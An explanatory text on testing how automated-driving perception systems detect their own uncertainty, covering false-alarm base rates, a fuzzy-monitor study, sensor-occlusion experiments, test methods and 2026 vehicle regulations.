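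An assessor measuring how long a system takes to resolve its doubts should report the longest times as well as the median and mean. Suppose nine doubts each take one second to resolve and a tenth takes ten minutes, during which the car blocks a lane. The median is one second and the mean is about a minute, so neither shows that a car blocked a lane for ten minutes.

### Why rare hazards cause frequent false alarms

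Suppose a monitor checks perception once a second for 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. Perception makes a hazardous error in 0.5% of those seconds. The monitor catches 90% of the errors and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other seconds.

| | Hazardous error | No hazardous error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 450 | 4,975 | 5,425 |
| No alarm | 50 | 94,525 | 94,575 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

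The monitor is right 95% of the time, yet only 8.3% of its alarms are real. It raises 179 false alarms an hour, or one every 20 seconds. If the car slows for five seconds each time, false alarms alone cut availability to about 75%. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 99.5% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor way to rank monitors.

With $\pi$ for the share of seconds with a hazardous error, $r$ for the share of errors caught and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

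$$P(\text{error}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

Reducing false alarms to one an hour requires lowering $f$ from 5% to about 0.03%. About 94% of alarms would then be real. But if hazardous errors occurred in only one second in 10,000, only about a quarter of the same monitor's alarms would be real. A test with many staged hazards therefore overstates the share of alarms that will be real on the road.

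A monitor can be useful even when few of its alarms are real. With the earlier losses of 1000 for a miss and 1 for slowing, the total loss over the test would be 500,000 for always proceeding, 100,000 for always slowing, and 55,425 for slowing only after alarms. An alarm justifies slowing but not hard braking, which requires a probability above 80% that the alarm is real. But few passengers would accept a car that slows every 20 seconds, which suggests that a loss of 1 is too low when needless slowing is this common.

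### The fuzzy monitor study

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* tested a monitor that predicts when a camera detector will miss something. The monitor uses the weather, road type, time of day and image qualities such as brightness and contrast. It sorts similar conditions into "fuzzy" groups, which an image can partly belong to, and attaches a readable rule to each group.

The researchers trained the monitor on 6,127 images from BDD100K and set aside 2,626 for testing. It found ten groups of conditions and linked two of them to unreliable detection. Those two were dark, low-contrast city streets on clear nights and one kind of overcast daytime city scene. They turned these into a written list of conditions in which the car shouldn't use the detector. An assessor can read and challenge such a list, which is much harder with a neural network.

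They then compared the monitor with three other trained classifiers and one that raised alarms at random, using images outside the two excluded groups. Their metrics were the share of images in which a monitor caught an error (safety gain), the share in which it overlooked one (residual hazard) and the share with a false alarm (availability cost). The first two add up to the total error rate, which makes it possible to work out what share of the hazardous misses each monitor caught:

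| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Images with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 40% | 43% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 38% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 23% | 40% |
| Neural network | 85% | 77% |
| Fuzzy | 0% | 3% |

A monitor that raises alarms at random on 40% of images will catch about 40% of the hazards. None of the trained monitors clearly did better than random alarms raised at the same rate. The neural network caught the most hazards because it raised an alarm on most images.

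The researchers conclude that the fuzzy monitor improved safety more than the others while keeping the detector available. The results support the claim about availability but not the one about safety, because the monitor caught no hazardous misses. Such misses remained even after the researchers had excluded the worst conditions, though they argue that this exclusion left little safety to gain. When the test counted every missed object, the monitor flagged about 4% of the images with a miss and 2.5% of those without.

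The ranking is also uncertain. The published rates correspond to only about 13 hazardous misses for most of the monitors, so one or two images could change the order. A more useful test would collect several hundred hazardous misses, set every monitor to the same false-alarm rate and compare how many each one catches.

### Covering the sensors artificially

An assessor can also damage sensor data on purpose and watch how the system responds. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025) did this with BEVFusion, a feature-level fusion network for cameras and lidar, in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*. They used the 6,019 validation frames of nuScenes and didn't retrain the network. They blurred parts of each image to imitate a fogged lens, using patterns from real dirty cameras, and removed lidar points at random to imitate fog or heavy rain.

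Dirty cameras lowered the camera-only score from 35.6 to 20.9 out of 100. With clean lidar data as well, the score fell only from 68.5 to 65.7. Losing lidar points did more damage:

| Lidar points removed | Lidar only | Lidar and clean cameras |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 68.5 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 67.3 |
| 60% | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| 80% | 48.1 | 59.1 |
| 90% | 34.1 | 50.1 |

For this network, a fallback that responds the same way to any covered sensor would be too cautious when cameras are covered or not cautious enough when lidar is. However, the score measures only object detection. A car with dirty cameras may still detect vehicles by lidar but be unable to read a traffic light.

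The experiment measured the network's accuracy but didn't test whether the network could detect a drop in that accuracy. An assessor could repeat it with a system that abstains, and count how many of the lost objects lie in regions marked as unknown. If the score falls by 18 points and the system marks no more of the road as unknown than before, it isn't detecting the drop.

The same group released a wider set of artificial faults called Occluded nuScenes (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, *Descriptor*, 2025). Occluded nuScenes keeps the original labels, so the assessor still knows where every labelled object is.

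| Fault | Settings | What an assessor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt or water on the cameras | Three levels | Does abstention rise with severity? |
| One of five radars switched off | Chosen at random | Does its area stop counting as observed? |
| Random errors in radar positions | 0.1 to 2 m | Do the stated errors grow, so that association still works? |
| Lidar cone removed | For example 30°, 60° or 90° | Does the cone become unobserved rather than free? |
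| Random loss of lidar points | Up to 99% | Does a missing detection count for less? |

A 30° cone-shaped gap in the lidar's view straight ahead is an especially useful test because at 45 m it is 24 m wide and hides the whole lane. The system fails if it still reports observed free space there without support from another sensor.

The set also includes scratches and light soiling. The light soiling reduced a standard measure of image similarity by only 0.07, compared with 0.88 for the heaviest dirt, but patterns from the same source cut BEVFusion's camera-only score by 41%. A monitor that measures only visible image damage might therefore miss a fault that makes detection much worse.

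Kumar, Brophy and colleagues acknowledge that artificial faults don't fully match real ones. Some of the differences affect abstention directly:

- Real fog removes distant lidar points first and can add false returns nearby. Random removal thins all distances equally and adds nothing.
- A parked van hides what is behind it but returns lidar pulses itself. A removed cone contains no returns at all, so it looks more like a blocked sensor than a van.
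- A broken radar stays broken. The script picks a new radar to switch off in every frame, so software that recognises faults by their persistence gets no fair test unless the assessor fixes the choice for a whole scene.
- Weather often degrades several sensors together. The BEVFusion tests of combined sensors degraded one at a time.

### What recordings cannot test

In an open-loop test, the software processes a recording, and its decisions don't affect what comes next. Such tests are cheap and repeatable, and assessors can compare several systems on identical data. They work well for checking when a system first abstains or asks for more data, but less well for checking what follows, because the recording contains only what the original car's sensors captured along its path.

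Suppose the recorded car kept going at 15 m/s, while the system being tested would have braked at 2 m/s² as soon as its sensors conflicted. Their distances from the pedestrian would soon differ:

| Time after the conflict | Recorded car | Tested car |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 30 m | 31 m |
| 2 s | 15 m | 19 m |
| 3 s | 0 m | 9 m |

For the first second, the recording is a good substitute for what the tested car would have seen, but by the third second it no longer is. If the tested car had moved left to see past a van, the recording would contain no view from that position. A pedestrian might also have behaved differently in front of a slower car.

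Some requests can still be tested. An assessor can withhold the recorded radar data until the software requests them, then supply them after a realistic delay. This works for a short look at data the original car collected, but not for a denser lidar scan the car never made or a reply from a remote assistant who was never asked.

In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change what its sensors receive next. A simulator can run the same scene with a car that holds its speed, one that slows and one that creeps forward for a better view. The assessor can then compare collisions, braking and delay across the runs to measure the value of the extra data. The weakness is the simulated sensor data. Hoss and colleagues note that real sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are hard to reproduce. For example, if the simulated lidar always detects dark clothing, waiting for another lidar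 frame will look more useful than it is.

Track tests use the real sensors, brakes and computer. An assessor can put a dummy in dark clothes behind a parked van, cover part of the lidar and repeat the run without the dummy. The assessor knows the dummy's exact position, so checking the system's output doesn't depend on the sensors being tested. A track allows far fewer runs than a simulator, so a sensible plan is to run some scenes in both, correct the simulator where the results differ and then use it to test many variations of the scenes.

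The whole-car stage should include failures in the fallback itself, such as a late remote reply or an interrupted message to the planner. A car can do badly at this stage even if its perception scores are good. If perception flags uncertainty 0.8 s before the car must brake, but the planner takes 1 s to respond, the car will brake too late.

### How much a clean test record proves

If a system fails with probability $p$ in each independent trial, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

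$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three, which gave the earlier figure of 3,000 clean cases for verifying a threshold of 1 in 1,000. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises the limit to about 1 in 630, and the assessor would need about 4,740 trials in total, with no second failure, to get back to 1 in 1,000. By the same reasoning, the fuzzy monitor, which caught none of about 13 hazardous misses, could still have a true catch rate of up to about 21%.

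The trials must be independent, and simulated ones often aren't. Suppose the 3,000 trials are 100 scenes with 30 small variations each. If results within a scene have a correlation of 0.5, the trials count as only about 190 independent ones under the earlier formula for correlated frames, and the limit rises to about 1.5%. If the variations make no difference, the trials count as only 100, and the limit is 3%.

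Test-track driving cannot establish very low failure rates. Showing that a system has fewer than one serious failure per million hours takes three million hours of driving without one. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving ten hours a day would need 100 days, and a software update during that time would make the earlier hours weaker evidence. The result would also apply only to the places and weather in which the fleet drove. Assessors therefore have to combine driving records with tests aimed at known weaknesses.

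### Voluntary standards

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera blinded by low sun. Developers following it look for the conditions that trigger such hazards and assess the risk. Hoss and colleagues reviewed the preliminary 2019 version, which gave examples of perception tests but did not specify how to design them. By its own account, that version was probably not enough for higher levels of automation. The full standard, published in 2022, covers those levels too.

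ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles, including their characteristic errors, the evidence for their safety, and monitoring after release. UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. In the early version that Hoss and colleagues reviewed, a claim that perception works well enough had to be supported by at least the rates of missed and falsely detected objects.

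None of these standards sets a universal limit on missed hazards or needless abstentions. The developer proposes the limits and has to justify them, so an assessor should check how the developer chose them as well as whether the car met them.

### Binding rules and rules still to come

The UN's vehicle forum approved two parallel texts on automated driving in June 2026. One is a draft regulation, No. 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The other is a global technical regulation, which countries have to write into their own law before it becomes binding there.

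Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. UN News (2026) reported that it would take effect in roughly a month, but the official notice from the United Nations (2026) started a six-month objection period on 30 July.

The texts describe what the car must achieve more than how to measure it. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the January draft of the global text required a system to detect and respond to objects relevant to its driving. Manufacturers also had to define the weather, lighting and roads in which it may operate. Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation* (2026) explains that the adopted version covers normal, critical and failure situations and the risks from a system's own limitations. Manufacturers must combine simulation, track tests and real driving.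 Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) confirm that the drafts relied more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on pass-or-fail tests.

The rules on stopping state when a car must reach a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for a minimal risk condition, but not how or where, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Manufacturers must report a failure to reach this condition, but SAE points out in a proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) that this duty doesn't cover a car that stops in an unsafe place. A robotaxi that stops in front of an ambulance could therefore count as a success under this reporting requirement.

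An older UN regulation on automated lane keeping is more specific about recognising limits. According to Hoss and colleagues, it sets a minimum field of view and requires the system to detect conditions that reduce its sensing range. An assessor can test this detection directly, for example by covering a sensor.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a car with conditional automation must carry out a manoeuvre that brings it to a minimal risk condition if the person responsible for taking over doesn't respond.

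The United States has no equivalent performance standard. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that countries in the global agreement are expected to start their own process for adopting a text, but may decide they can't use it. For now, NHTSA relies on recalls and defect investigations, such as the one into Tesla's visibility warnings. In June 2026 it withdrew a proposed voluntary evaluation programme, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

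NHTSA plans a standard for how autonomous vehicles behave. The Office of Management and Budget's federal rulemaking agenda lists it at the earliest stage, with a first request for comments scheduled for October 2026. The agency wants to define "behavioral competencies" and test them objectively and repeatably. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg that manufacturers should be able to know with certainty whether a vehicle passes (Stillman, *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*).

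A fixed list of scenes is the easiest way to provide that kind of certainty, but developers can prepare for it, and abstention matters most in scenes they didn't prepare for. An opinion piece in Streetsblog argues that the standard should make manufacturers show what a car does when its confidence drops. One way to keep such a test objective would be to publish the measures and pass marks but vary the obstacles, positions and sensor faults without notice.

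NHTSA aims to finish the requirements before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. According to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026), a $5 million research consortium will gather data for them under a three-year programme announced in July 2026. If the programme runs its full length, its last results will arrive about six months after that target date.
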